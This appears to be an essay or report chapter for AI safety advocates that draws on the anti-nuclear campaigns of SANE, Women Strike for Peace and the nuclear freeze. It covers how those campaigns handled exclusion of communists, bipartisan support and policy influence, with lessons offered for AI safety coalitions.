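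## Deciding whom to exclude: the campaigns against nuclear testing

Opponents can attack a campaign through the people who work for it, even when its demand is popular. Around 1960, two American groups that wanted to end nuclear testing were accused of sheltering communists. One expelled suspects, and the other refused to ask people whether they were communists. AI safety advocates may face a similar choice if someone exposes the past of an ally's staff.

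Both groups drew on the fear of fallout. Atmospheric tests spread radioactive substances such as strontium-90, which reached children through milk, and some worried parents sent their children's baby teeth to be tested.

### SANE and Senator Dodd

The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) began in June 1957 with a meeting in New York. Norman Cousins, editor of the magazine *Saturday Review*, and the Quaker Clarence Pickett brought together 27 people, including some from business, science, labour and the churches, according to a history of disarmament campaigns by Pace University. A year later SANE had about 130 chapters representing some 25,000 people, according to the encyclopaedia entry *National Committee For a Sane Nuclear Policy*.

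In May 1960 SANE held a rally at Madison Square Garden in New York. Its pamphlet about the rally includes the names of the Democratic governor of Michigan, the head of the auto workers' union, the socialist Norman Thomas and Alfred Landon, the Republican candidate for president in 1936. Nearly 20,000 people came, according to the National Guardian (1960), a left-wing weekly that supported the cause.

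On the eve of the rally, Senator Thomas Dodd, a Connecticut Democrat, subpoenaed one of its organisers, Henry Abrams. Dodd was leading an investigation for the Senate Internal Security Subcommittee and questioned Abrams about his political beliefs and associations. Abrams refused to cooperate, and SANE dismissed him. Cousins later testified voluntarily. According to Dodd, Cousins agreed to help rid SANE of communists.

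On 26 May SANE's board publicly disowned communists in the organisation, but Dodd still attacked SANE in a Senate speech. The National Guardian (1960) reported that by October his subcommittee had subpoenaed 38 people about their work for peace, most of them active in SANE. Several leading members resigned, including Robert Gilmore, who chaired SANE's executive committee.

Delegates from the chapters argued about this at a conference in Chicago that October. They shelved a clause that would have barred communists and fascists "at any level of the organization", but gave the board a vote of confidence. The conference could only advise the board, which the members did not elect. The Harvard Crimson's *Back SANE Against Eastland* reports that in November the national committee cancelled the charters of its New York groups and set up new neighbourhood committees. Many of the old groups resented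 having to apply again.

### The case for the rule and the case against

SANE's leaders preferred losing some members to tainting the whole organisation, and they wanted the American establishment to take them seriously, according to Pace University. They also excluded communists because SANE wanted every country to stop testing, and someone who took orders from the Communist Party could hardly criticise Soviet tests. Cousins said the rule excluded "not only communists but anyone not free to apply the same standards" to other countries as to the United States. This mattered in August 1961, when the Soviet Union broke a testing moratorium of almost three years and SANE had to be able to condemn it.

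The accusation had some basis too. Gus Hall, who led the American Communist Party, had ordered members to join existing peace organisations, according to the House Committee on Un-American Activities' *Communist Activities in the Peace Movement* (1963). But his order does not show that communists controlled the organisations they joined. David Riesman, a sociologist who defended SANE, said that its management was completely free of communists, but that it was hard to stop them doing the legwork for local committees.

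Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, was the best-known critic of the rule. He had organised a petition against nuclear tests, signed by 11,021 scientists in 49 countries. Dodd's subcommittee demanded the names of the people who had helped him circulate it, and Pauling refused twice, in June and October 1960, because he expected reprisals against them. He held that the cause of peace was "inseparable from the cause of Civil Liberties". Ten newspapers, including the *New York Times*, ran editorials in his favour, and the subcommittee did not try to have him punished for contempt. But few people had a Nobel Prize to protect them, and the National Guardian (1961) reported that the attacks on Pauling continued into that year.

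Another critic, writing about the Chicago conference in the *National Guardian* under the name Scorpio, thought that SANE had brought the later subpoenas on itself, because its dismissal of Abrams had shown Dodd how far he could go. This is only partly convincing. Dodd pursued Abrams before SANE had conceded anything, and he also pursued Pauling, who conceded nothing.

Scorpio was right, however, that concessions would not end the accusations. In March 1961, four months after SANE had closed its New York groups, Senator James Eastland of Mississippi accused it of communist infiltration again. He relied on secret testimony from 24 witnesses. Nine had chaired local groups in New York and had invoked the Fifth Amendment, which lets people refuse to give evidence against themselves. SANE replied that it had already dealt with the matter. But its ban on communists had also given its accusers a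 new standard to hold it to, because SANE now had to explain any communist found among its members.

### Women Strike for Peace

Some of SANE's own supporters wanted a different approach. In September 1961 Dagmar Wilson, who described herself as a housewife, invited a few women to her home in Washington to plan a one-day strike against the arms race. They spread the call by telephone and chain letter (Robinson, 2021, *The Power of Women Strike for Peace*). The organisers estimated that 50,000 women in 60 cities took part on 1 November. Amy Swerdlow, a historian who belonged to Women Strike for Peace, could not verify the number.

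Many of these women had worked with SANE and thought its male leaders too slow and its structure too hierarchical. They had also seen how much damage the anti-communist investigations did. They therefore set up Women Strike for Peace (WSP) without formal membership or dues and let local groups act as they liked. In 1962 WSP declared that it consisted of women "of all races creeds and political persuasions". This was unusual among liberal organisations. The American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP, the leading Black civil rights organisation, had both adopted rules against communists, according to The Nation's *Remembering Dagmar Wilson*.

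Having no formal membership protected the women less than they may have hoped. Blanche Posner, a volunteer, told a newspaper that the New York office had the names of 6,000 local supporters on file. The House Committee on Un-American Activities, a counterpart to Dodd's subcommittee, later asked her whether any of those names had come from communists.

### The hearings of December 1962

The House committee summoned more than a dozen witnesses, most of them from WSP's New York section. Women who feared such a summons usually kept quiet about it, but WSP sent telegrams urging supporters everywhere to ask the committee's chairman for a chance to testify too. Its letter offered hospitality for them and their children. Women, some with children, filled the hearing room, cheered the witnesses and gave them roses.

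Posner, the first of them to testify, lectured the committee on mothers who saw strontium-90 in their children's breakfast milk. She invoked the Fifth Amendment when the committee's lawyer asked about the Communist Party, and several of the others did the same. One woman said she was not a communist and had not been one for more than five years, but would not say whether she had formally resigned.

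Wilson testified last. The lawyer tried to show that the New York section really ran the movement, and asked who had appointed whom. She told him that nobody controlled anybody and nobody had been appointed, and that this was hard to explain to "the masculine mind". Asked whether she would knowingly let a communist take a leading position, she answered that she could not control who joined and did not want to, and that unless everybody in the world joined the fight, "then God help us".

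The lawyer then asked about Nazis and fascists. According to the official transcript, Wilson doubted that WSP could get them. The committee added in a footnote that reporters and its own members remembered a different reply, "If only we could get them on our side". Finally, the lawyer asked whether he was right that she planned no action against communists in leading positions, and she said, "Certainly not." The acting chairman, Clyde Doyle, still complimented her on her leadership.

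Most of the press mocked the committee. Herblock, the *Washington Post*'s cartoonist, drew a congressman arriving late and asking which was un-American, women or peace. The *New York Times* reported applause and laughter on its front page, but the main headline, reproduced in New Histories, was "Pacifist Testifies Nazis And Reds May Aid Group", which an opponent could have used unchanged in a leaflet.

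WSP came out of the hearings stronger, but the committee treated its women unequally. It told Wilson at the start that it had no evidence she had communist sympathies. It published whatever it had on the New York witnesses, including a claim that one of them had signed a Communist Party election petition in 1946. An organisation can refuse to screen its own members, but it can't stop a congressional committee from questioning them. Wilson's success didn't protect her for long either. By January 1965 she and another WSP member, Donna Allen, faced charges of contempt of Congress for refusing to testify in a closed hearing, according to the Wisconsin Historical Society's *HUAC Opposition*.

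### The campaign for the test-ban treaty

Cousins, meanwhile, was working with the White House, as the historian Lawrence Wittner recounts in *Looking Back*, an article for the Arms Control Association. In late 1962 the Pope asked Cousins to see the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about relations with the Vatican. President Kennedy also had Cousins tell Khrushchev that he wanted a treaty against nuclear tests. Talks then stalled over how many inspections each side would allow, and Kennedy sent Cousins back in April 1963. After six hours of conversation, Khrushchev accepted that the two governments had honestly misunderstood each other.

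Cousins next urged Kennedy to give a speech that would change the mood between the United States and the Soviet Union, and wrote a draft. Kennedy gave the speech in June. On 5 August, the two countries' foreign ministers and Britain's signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

The treaty still needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present. Kennedy formed a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to campaign for it, with Cousins as its chief planner. On 7 August Kennedy told the organisers that the job would be very tough and that they had his total support, according to an article in Common Dreams (2013). The committee included religious leaders, union representatives, business executives, Nobel laureates and people from peace organisations. Cousins met congressional leaders and White House officials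 to plan the campaign, and debated the treaty on television with the physicist Edward Teller, its most prominent opponent.

Unlike SANE, the new committee let a company director support one treaty without joining a peace movement that senators had accused of disloyalty. A senator who worried about looking soft on the Soviet Union could also point to the businessmen and clergy among its members.

It is uncertain how many minds the committee changed. *Common Dreams* says that 80% of the public opposed the treaty in August and that the committee reversed this in just over a month. A swing that large would be extraordinary, and Wittner partly credits the vote to anti-nuclear feeling that was already widespread and strong.

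On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The two parties supported it at similar rates, with Democrats voting for it by 55 to 11 (83%) and Republicans by 25 to 8 (76%). With 99 senators voting, the treaty needed 66 votes, so its 55 Democratic supporters needed at least 11 Republican votes to pass it.

### Which policy worked better

SANE lost more people through its policy than WSP did, since it closed whole groups in its largest city. It is harder to establish how many left for good, because some members of the old groups will have joined the new committees. SANE could still attract a crowd, at least at first. In October 1960, at the height of the dispute, 5,000 people came to a rally in Boston where a governor spoke, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Gov. Williams Keynotes Rally for Peace* (1960). WSP had no formal members to lose, and it gained some people whom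 SANE had disappointed.

WSP also did better in the press, only partly because of its policy on communists. Its supporters wore white gloves and flowered hats and talked about their children. This image helped to make radical criticism of the Cold War respectable, according to the Jewish Women's Archive's *Women strike for peace*. Male organisers in New York could not have copied it. The women also had two and a half years to learn from SANE's troubles, and Pauling had meanwhile shown that a witness could defy such a committee and keep newspapers' support.

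SANE had much better access to government than WSP. WSP sent about 50 women to the disarmament talks in Geneva and constantly visited members of Congress, but Kennedy did not ask Wilson to negotiate with Khrushchev. SANE's rule may have helped, since a president might well have hesitated to use an envoy whose organisation openly admitted communists. But Cousins also had his own influence as the editor of a national magazine, and in 1956, before SANE existed, he had helped persuade the Democratic candidate for president to campaign against nuclear tests.

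The treaty does not settle the question, because both groups were campaigning when it passed. According to Robinson, Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, later credited WSP, SANE and Pauling with persuading the president. SANE had expelled communists, WSP had refused to, and Pauling had publicly criticised the expulsions. The three may have helped one another, with WSP keeping up public pressure while Cousins talked to officials who would not have met WSP's more radical supporters.

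The treaty also had other causes. A writer in The New York Review of Books doubts that public opinion alone would have produced it, and points to the shock of the Cuban missile crisis and Khrushchev's need to spend less on weapons. Meyer, in *How to Save the World*, adds that politicians rarely admit that protesters influenced them on national security, so their memoirs are poor evidence either way. He also notes that the number of nuclear tests rose after the treaty because the governments moved them underground. Campaigners who wanted disarmament got much less than they asked for.

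### Disloyalty and partisanship

Dodd accused some of SANE's members of serving a foreign power, but he did not accuse the group of working for the Democrats. He was a Democrat himself, as were Eastland and Kennedy, and he agreed with much of what SANE wanted. In May 1963 he and Senator Hubert Humphrey introduced a resolution in favour of a ban on tests in the atmosphere and oceans. Opponents of the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s similarly claimed that the Soviets directed it, and those who now say that the Future of Life Institute helps China come close to making the same kind of accusation.

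SANE's history is poor evidence on whether an alliance with unions would make AI safety look partisan, because SANE was accused of disloyalty rather than partisanship. A charge of disloyalty frightens supporters in both parties, whereas a charge of partisanship mainly drives away supporters in one. An organisation accused of sheltering foreign agents can investigate and expel any it finds, but one accused of being a front for the Democrats gains little by expelling Democrats, who have done nothing wrong, and would do better to recruit Republicans.

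The SANE case is better evidence on guilt by association, which both kinds of charge rely on. SANE's supporters pointed out in 1961 that its programme matched official American policy on disarmament. Its accusers therefore had little to gain by attacking the programme, and attacked the people in SANE instead. After SANE dismissed Abrams, senators continued to make the same accusations, although its demands had not changed.

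For an AI coalition, the most useful part of SANE's rule is Cousins's test of whether a member is free to criticise all sides equally. A coalition could apply it to a group that cannot criticise the AI company that funds it, or to one that condemns dangerous models only when a rival country builds them. This would exclude people for something that affects the campaign's work, as the Center for AI Safety did when it parted with John Sherman over his public remarks. A coalition that adopts such a rule before anyone complains can also hear the accused member's side before deciding, whereas SANE had to decide about Abrams just before a rally, while a senator was watching.

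## Seeking support from both parties: the nuclear freeze campaign

SANE tried to protect itself by controlling who could belong. Twenty years later, the Nuclear Weapons Freeze Campaign relied more on the wording of its demand. It asked the United States and the Soviet Union to simultaneously stop adding to their nuclear weapons, so that Americans who distrusted the Soviet government could support it too. Most Americans supported the freeze, including many who voted for Ronald Reagan. Yet by 1984 it was part of the Democratic Party's platform, and the party's presidential candidate lost 49 of the 50 states that year.

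### A halt on both sides

In the late 1970s several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did. Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher who had been giving talks to such groups since 1975, thought they needed a goal that more people could accept. In mid-1979 she suggested a nuclear freeze and an end to military intervention abroad, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. By December she had dropped the goal of ending intervention. She told the annual meeting of Mobilization for Survival, a large anti-nuclear organisation, that the great majority of Americans would agree with the activists if they asked both superpowers to stop.

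Forsberg's four-page "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race" appeared in April 1980. It proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union immediately stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to carry them. Each would keep its existing weapons, which could already destroy the other many times over, and they could negotiate reductions later. Forsberg argued that each country could check the other's compliance by existing means, and more easily than under the complicated limits of earlier treaties. Neither would have to count the other's new missiles, because a single one would break the agreement.

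Peace groups could supply thousands of committed activists, but Forsberg thought no major disarmament effort could succeed without "middle-of-the-road citizens" (quoted in Santese, 2023, *The SDI*). A two-sided freeze gave such people less reason to fear American weakness, since the United States would freeze its arsenal only if the Soviet Union did. It also pre-empted the charge that the campaign served Moscow.

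The drawback was that Congress could not carry out a two-sided freeze by itself. A president who disliked the idea could say he wanted an agreement too, then negotiate slowly or on different terms. PauseAI UK follows Forsberg's reasoning in asking each AI company to promise to stop if all the others do, and its request has the same drawback.

### How far public support reached

Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace organisations first, then large interest groups and the wider public, and to enter electoral politics only at the end. But in November 1980, to the dismay of the movement's leaders, activists in western Massachusetts put the freeze on the ballot in three state senate districts, and it passed in 59 of 62 towns. According to Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With*, Reagan carried 33 of the communities that voted on the freeze, and 30 of those backed it.

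The result is slightly weaker evidence of support among Reagan voters than it sounds. A third candidate, John Anderson, ran for president that year, so Reagan could win a town with well under half the vote, and the freeze could pass there without many of his supporters. It still shows that the proposal could win in places that had just rejected a Democratic president.

The campaign's leaders then tried to keep it respectable. They turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and set up their headquarters in St Louis, in the middle of the country. Their first coordinator, Randy Kehler, had served 22 months in prison for refusing to cooperate with the draft, but Wittner describes him as clean-cut, articulate and good at building consensus. Longstanding pacifists still ran the campaign, but their demands and behaviour were moderate.

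In 1982 ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties voted on the freeze. It passed everywhere except Arizona and three of the cities and counties. By the campaign's own count, it won about 60% of more than 19 million votes. By November 1983, more than 370 city councils and one or both houses of 23 state legislatures had endorsed it. So had every major religious body except the fundamentalist denominations, as well as groups unconnected with defence, such as the American Nurses Association.

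In five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported a freeze and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982. But the polls measured agreement with an idea more than loyalty to a movement. In March 1982, 60% of people in a *Newsweek* poll supported a freeze, while 43% had not heard of the campaign for one.

The vote in California suggests that this support could shrink in a hard-fought campaign. Reagan spoke against the freeze in his home state, and the actor Charlton Heston appeared in a television advertisement saying that the Soviets would not honour it. Supporters spent about $2 million on advertisements, and the measure passed by only 52% to 48%. The same day, Californians elected Pete Wilson, a Republican who opposed the freeze, to the Senate, so a candidate could evidently reject a popular proposal and still win.

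### Support in Congress

Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican from Oregon, introduced the freeze in the Senate in March 1982. Hatfield's sponsorship was more than token, since he had proposed a freeze on deploying strategic nuclear weapons in 1979, before Forsberg published her Call. In the main votes that followed, some Republicans supported the freeze, but most of its opponents were Republicans.

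| Date | Vote | Result | Division between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1982 | House Foreign Affairs Committee backs a freeze | 26–9 | Seven Republicans in favour |
| August 1982 | House replaces it with a text Reagan supports | 204–202 | At least a dozen Democrats sided with Reagan |
| March 1983 | The committee backs a new version | 27–9 | Four Republicans and all but one Democrat in favour |
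| May 1983 | House passes it with many amendments | 278–149 | Opponents mainly Republican, but at least nine Republicans in favour |
| October 1983 | Senate sets a freeze amendment aside | 58–40 | Fewer votes for the freeze than there were Democratic senators |

The minimum figures for the two full House votes are based on the number of seats each party held. Republicans had about 192 seats in August 1982, too few to supply all 204 votes for Reagan's text. Democrats had fewer than 270 in May 1983. Some Democrats voted against the freeze that month, so the number of Republicans who voted for it was probably well above nine. The Illinois delegation split along party lines, except for one Democrat, according to Illinois Issues (1983).

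The vote of August 1982 was so close that the White House called or wrote to virtually every wavering member, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Despite House vote, nuclear freeze may prove potent come November*. The text that won also promised a freeze, but only after both countries had sharply reduced their strategic forces to equal levels (Congressional Research Service, 1982). Forsberg wanted the freeze first and the reductions later. The order mattered because Reagan's version let the United States keep building new missiles while it negotiated. But members of Congress could tell voters that they had supported a freeze whichever way they voted.

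Democrats gained seats in the election that November, and the freeze passed the House easily the following May, but by then it meant much less. The resolution had grown from 16 lines to 152, according to Cortright's *Peace Movements and Policy* (2024). Leon Panetta, a California Democrat, told colleagues that hawks and doves alike could "interpret anything you want in this resolution". The resolution let each side replace old weapons one for one and did not stop the United States from modernising its arsenal before a treaty took effect (Voteview, *98th Congress > House > Vote 83*). Just before the final vote, Reagan's supporters added a clause that would cancel any freeze if reductions did not follow in time (NZPA-Reuter, *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts*).

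Reagan called the amended resolution greatly improved but still refused to support it. The week after it passed, Congress authorised money for the MX, a new missile with ten warheads, so some of the politicians who had voted to halt new weapons were also willing to fund one. The Republican-controlled Senate never adopted the freeze.

Maar concludes that many members of Congress supported the idea of the freeze but were not committed to it. A campaign that wants votes from both parties will always face pressure to accept such amendments, and the May 1983 vote shows that they can weaken a resolution even as it wins a large majority. Cortright, who took part in the campaign, still counts the vote as a gain, because newspapers reported that the House had approved a freeze and because Reagan's opposition made the decision look important.

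### Whether to add other causes

The campaign's biggest demonstration drew nearly a million people to New York on 12 June 1982, during a United Nations session on disarmament. Its theme was "Freeze the Arms Race—Fund Human Needs", which added a claim about government spending to Forsberg's demand. Someone who wanted fewer missiles and lower welfare spending could support only the first half.

Black and Third World groups clashed with the larger peace organisations over who should lead the rally and what it should demand. Forsberg had made such a clash more likely in 1979 by dropping military intervention from her proposal. This made the proposal easier for conservatives to accept, but it left out the main concern of people who campaigned about Central America or South Africa. *The American Peace Movements* (2002), a history written from the left, criticises the freeze campaign for being slow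 to join these campaigners.

In Memphis, local activists added a demand for social spending to the freeze campaign. At a conference in April 1982, members of the freeze group met the Concerned Tenants of Public Housing, who were fighting budget cuts and the sale of their homes to private developers. A workshop of labour, Black and education groups wrote a local version of the national petition. Their version called for a halt to new nuclear weapons and for the government to spend the money on human needs instead. Both the freeze group and the tenants adopted it. Catherine Howell of the tenants' organisation said that everyone in public housing knew about the dangers of nuclear war and that many had already seen relatives go off to fight.

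Some freeze supporters thought this was a mistake. They feared losing the money and political influence of people who favoured disarmament but wanted cuts in social programmes or were undecided about them. Pack Matthews and David Stebbins replied in Southern Exposure, a magazine about the American South, that nobody asked to sign in Memphis had yet disputed that social cuts were paying for weapons. They worked for a local peace and justice centre that supported the alliance, so they were not neutral. People who dislike a petition also tend to walk past without explaining why. But they were right that the wider petition, unlike the national one, gave tenants a reason to take part.

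Peace groups in Nashville and Memphis, in turn, feared that the popular freeze would draw attention from their older projects, such as research on American intervention in Central America. Matthews and Stebbins reported that this had not been much of a problem so far, partly because the Memphis freeze group became independent and the older groups could return to their own work. Anti-discrimination groups today have the same fear that AI safety will draw attention from their work.

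Local groups could write their own petitions, so the Memphis activists did not have to persuade those in St Louis to change the national demand. A member of Congress could support the freeze without taking a position on public housing. But the arrangement gave the tenants little say in the national campaign.

Twenty-five national unions backed the freeze, by Wittner's count, which was unusual for a labour movement that had been rather hawkish during the Cold War. The AFL-CIO declined to endorse the California measure in 1982, arguing that the Senate should first ratify an existing treaty, SALT II, but by October 1983 it was calling for a freeze too. This support is surprising because an editor at SANE estimated that a freeze in 1983 might put more than 300,000 jobs at risk, and few freeze groups had any plan for those workers. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, campaigners who wanted to convert a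 nuclear weapons plant to other uses had not convinced its workers that they would find new jobs. Unions may have found the freeze easy to endorse partly because nobody expected it to close a factory soon.

*The American Peace Movements* argues that the campaign failed to draw fully on working people, despite these endorsements. Union members marched in large numbers, and support in the referendums came especially from Black and other working-class voters. But most of the leaders were white and middle-class, and many were women. The book blames this narrow leadership for some of the campaign's limits, though different leaders would still have faced Reagan and a Republican Senate.

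Activists also quarrelled over money. The businessman Harold Willens paid for much of the California campaign and made decisions in Los Angeles that activists in the north of the state resented. One activist complained that the campaign had spent so much on advertising but still could not produce 100 letters to a congressman at short notice. In Memphis, some organisers opposed a new committee that would give money to candidates. They thought politicians would endorse the freeze because they wanted donations, rather than because they believed in it or their voters wanted it.

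### How the Reagan White House answered

Reagan's staff at first worried more about protests in Europe than about the freeze campaign. This changed in spring 1982, with the Kennedy-Hatfield resolution and the growing number of petitions. In April, William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote in a memo that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security opportunity and challenge. His deputy, Robert McFarlane, led a group to oppose it that included officials from the CIA and the Defense and State Departments.

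The memos that Maar found in Reagan's presidential library show that Reagan's advisers took the campaign seriously and did not plan simply to attack it. Red Cavaney, a White House aide, thought they could not neutralise it completely and should avoid mocking people whose beliefs rested on morality. He suggested working through the media and friendly think tanks instead. James Cicconi, another aide, argued that the administration would win over few freeze supporters unless it also used the word "freeze". The text that the House adopted in August used the word, calling for a freeze after reductions.

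In public, Reagan combined reassurance with accusations. In April 1982 he said that nobody could win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and told protesters, "I'm with you". In May he proposed talks with the Soviet Union on reducing long-range weapons. But in October he said that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating honest supporters of the freeze, and in November he said that foreign agents had helped to start the campaign. As evidence, he cited two *Reader's Digest* articles and a House Intelligence Committee report. The committee's chairman replied that FBI and CIA officials had found no evidence of Soviet control, and an FBI report published in March 1983 supported the chairman's account.

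The campaign's best answer to such charges was its own proposal, which would have restricted the Soviet Union as much as the United States. But the campaign became almost too careful about appearing even-handed. According to *The American Peace Movements*, the national campaign refused to publicise that the Soviet government had accepted the idea of a freeze. Its leaders reasoned that they could not keep demanding Soviet agreement once people knew the Soviets had agreed, and that without this demand they would look one-sided. Their silence gave up a good argument that a freeze was achievable.

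The White House also worked with religious conservatives. Jerry Falwell, founder of the Moral Majority, bought newspaper advertisements that mocked "freezeniks" and said that defeating the freeze mattered more than abortion or school prayer. Phyllis Schlafly, another conservative campaigner, offered to lobby against it. In March 1983 Reagan told the National Association of Evangelicals that a freeze would reward the Soviet "evil empire". But evangelicals favoured a freeze by more than three to one in a Gallup poll, and Billy Graham, the country's best-known evangelical preacher, supported it.

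Catholics worried Reagan's advisers more, because many had left the Democrats to vote for him in 1980 and their bishops now supported a freeze. An anonymous letter that circulated in the administration in December 1982 recommended talking about abortion, since the bishops also opposed abortion and disagreed among themselves about which issue should come first. Maar does not establish that anyone followed this advice, but the letter shows how opponents can look for a second issue that divides a coalition's members or on which they agree with the other side. Reagan had already tried something similar in August, in a speech to Catholics in Hartford. They applauded warmly when he talked about abortion and school prayer, but only mildly when he defended nuclear deterrence.

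On 23 March 1983, while the House was debating the freeze, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a programme of research into a missile shield. Critics called it Star Wars. Reagan said it could make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Some of his allies had hoped for such a programme partly because of its effect on domestic politics, and Gregory Fossedal of the Heritage Foundation had written that it would undercut the freeze movement. SDI also let Reagan promise an end to the nuclear threat without accepting any limit on American weapons.

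Freeze campaigners replied that SDI would start an arms race in space, violate an existing treaty and make further agreements harder to reach. They made these arguments in fact sheets but organised no public events about SDI, because they found it hard to get people to march against a research project. Santese thinks Reagan calmed some of the fear on which the campaign depended. If so, Reagan made the freeze seem less urgent but not less desirable, since average support in polls did not fall that year.

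The White House took a similar approach in November 1983, when nearly 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear war in Kansas. Officials did not dispute the horrors in the film. One adviser suggested asking viewers how to prevent such a war, and answering that they should support Reagan's policies.

### The election of 1984

All the main Democratic candidates for president endorsed the freeze in 1984. Freeze activists went to the party's convention as delegates and got the freeze into its platform. Their political committee, Freeze Voter, organised thousands of volunteers for the nominee, Walter Mondale. They had few other options, because Reagan opposed the freeze and was running for a second term. But the freeze campaign now depended on a party that Maar describes as lukewarm about it and a candidate who failed to make arms control a defining issue.

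Reagan campaigned as a man of peace. He spoke of compromise with the Soviet Union, imagined an American couple and a Soviet couple finding they had much in common, and met the Soviet foreign minister shortly before the election. He won 59% of the vote to Mondale's 41%.

Many freeze supporters must have voted for Reagan. If 72% of voters still favoured a freeze, as in the 1983 polls, then at least 31% (72 + 59 − 100) supported it and voted for Reagan, who won 59% of the vote. That would be more than half of his voters. The freeze had become a Democratic cause in the election but not among the public. It helped Mondale very little, because people who agreed with him about nuclear weapons cared more about other things or thought Reagan would also keep the peace.

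Maar writes that Reagan's victory did irreparable damage to the Freeze Campaign. Cortright disagrees, pointing out that the wider movement stayed active and won some of its most concrete results afterwards. They differ partly because Maar is describing the campaign and Cortright the wider movement. The campaign had lost momentum, and news coverage fell sharply after 1983, but groups such as SANE kept growing until at least 1986 and their lobbyists became more skilled.

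In 1987 the Freeze Campaign merged with SANE. By then its single demand no longer attracted enough people to justify a separate campaign. The merged organisation, later renamed Peace Action, worked on more issues than the freeze. *The American Peace Movements* reports that a book prepared for the merger included a call to accept communists as genuine contributors, so the activists were at least willing to discuss reversing SANE's 1960 policy of excluding them.

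### Britain and the Labour Party

In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) wanted the country to give up its nuclear weapons whether or not anyone else did. It also opposed the American cruise missiles that NATO planned to station there. Many marchers opposed both sides' missiles, and Cortright recalls placards in London and Bonn that rejected the new American weapons and the Soviet SS-20 alike. But the Labour Party, led by Michael Foot, a longtime CND supporter, went into the June 1983 general election promising a non-nuclear defence policy that did not depend on Soviet agreement.

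Labour won 28% of the vote and 209 seats, against 397 for Margaret Thatcher's Conservatives. Its defence policy hurt the party, since most British voters opposed giving up the country's nuclear weapons unilaterally, even though many disliked the cruise missiles. Labour politicians also disagreed in public about what the policy meant, and the former prime minister James Callaghan criticised it during the campaign. A different defence policy might have made the defeat smaller, but Labour would probably still have lost, because Britain had won the Falklands War a year earlier and a new centrist alliance, formed partly by politicians who had left Labour, took a quarter of the vote.

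Mondale also lost heavily, even though most Americans supported the two-sided freeze he proposed. A moderate demand evidently cannot win an election for a party that voters reject for other reasons, but it may still affect what happens afterwards. Because the freeze campaign had asked for negotiations, Reagan could adopt much of its language and promise to negotiate with the Soviets. Thatcher could not adopt even part of unilateral disarmament without abandoning her position. Labour dropped the policy in 1989, after losing another election with it.

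The missiles arrived in Britain and West Germany in late 1983, and many European campaigners concluded that they had failed. Four years later, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed a treaty that eliminated all of these missiles and the Soviet SS-20s. Activists at a conference of the German Greens in 1987 were unsure whether to count this as their success.

### How far the freeze changed policy

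There is strong evidence that the campaign changed what Reagan said. The memos show his staff planning a new message in response to it, and he changed his tone in April 1982, three years before Gorbachev came to power. The campaign also seems to have affected when he made his proposals. Santese argues that public pressure in some ways forced him to announce his plan for reducing long-range weapons before he had finished the military build-up he wanted to negotiate from. However, many observers thought he had designed his early offers for the Soviets to refuse.

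The effect on the treaties is much harder to establish. Wittner credits the movement with a large part in them. He cites Reagan's remark to his secretary of state in autumn 1983 that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. Gorbachev said that antiwar movements had influenced his thinking, and he met their leaders often. Paul Lettow and other historians say instead that Reagan had long hated nuclear weapons and acted on his own convictions. Reagan's remark fits both accounts, since he might have welcomed public pressure as an excuse to propose what he already wanted.

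Maar, who thinks the campaign was effective, replies that admirers of Reagan's convictions neglect domestic politics, and that Reagan left nuclear policy largely to advisers who detested arms control. This is a fair reason to doubt that Reagan had a plan, but it does not explain why he signed a treaty with Gorbachev when he could have kept refusing. The sociologist David Meyer, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the freeze, takes a middle position in Politics Outdoors' *Froze and reversed the arms race* (2026). He calls the outcome both less and more than most activists had imagined, and thinks the movement mattered but that Gorbachev made the agreements possible.

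Wittner overstates the campaign's success when he says it had secured its objectives by the early 1990s. The United States and the Soviet Union had stopped nuclear tests and reduced their arsenals by then, but the Soviet Union had also collapsed, which would have ended much of the arms race anyway.

The campaigners' influence on Congress is easier to trace. In December 1982 Congress withheld money to manufacture the first MX missiles. According to *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983), no modern president had lost a vote over an important weapons programme before. The government had planned 200 of these missiles but eventually deployed 50. The coalition against them included peace groups, environmentalists, taxpayers' organisations, Native American communities and ranchers. The Mormon church in Utah also spoke out, because the missiles would have moved around a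 huge area of Utah and Nevada. Cortright admits that the MX was an easy target, since the plan might have failed even without opposition. Still, this coalition, whose members had very different politics but a single missile to defeat, achieved a more definite result than the House's vote for a general freeze.

A researcher who has taken part in several protests against AI estimated that protests made Reagan's shift towards a freeze 20 to 40 percentage points more likely, and the later treaties 5 to 15 points more likely. For example, if the treaties would have had a 50% chance without protests, they would have had a 55% to 65% chance with them.

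These figures are little more than guesses based on a few hours' reading about each case. The researcher did not say how likely each event would have been without protests. An early version subtracted that probability from 100%, as if the protests had made the event certain. A reader pointed out that if an event had a 70% chance without protests and 75% with them, the protests added five points, not 30, and the researcher corrected the definition. The larger estimate is also for something that did not quite happen, because Reagan changed his language and his approach to negotiations but never accepted a freeze.

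The figure for the treaties should at least be the smaller one, since a treaty needed Soviet agreement and a speech did not. Another reader doubted that much could be learned about AI from such cases, because AI developers can spend far more on lobbying than the opponents of most earlier protests could. The researcher answered that energy and biotechnology companies also had a lot to lose. Neither industry is a close match for the freeze, however, because nuclear missile makers sell almost entirely to governments, while AI companies sell to millions of people who may not want a pause.

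## Checking whether AI safety has become one party's cause

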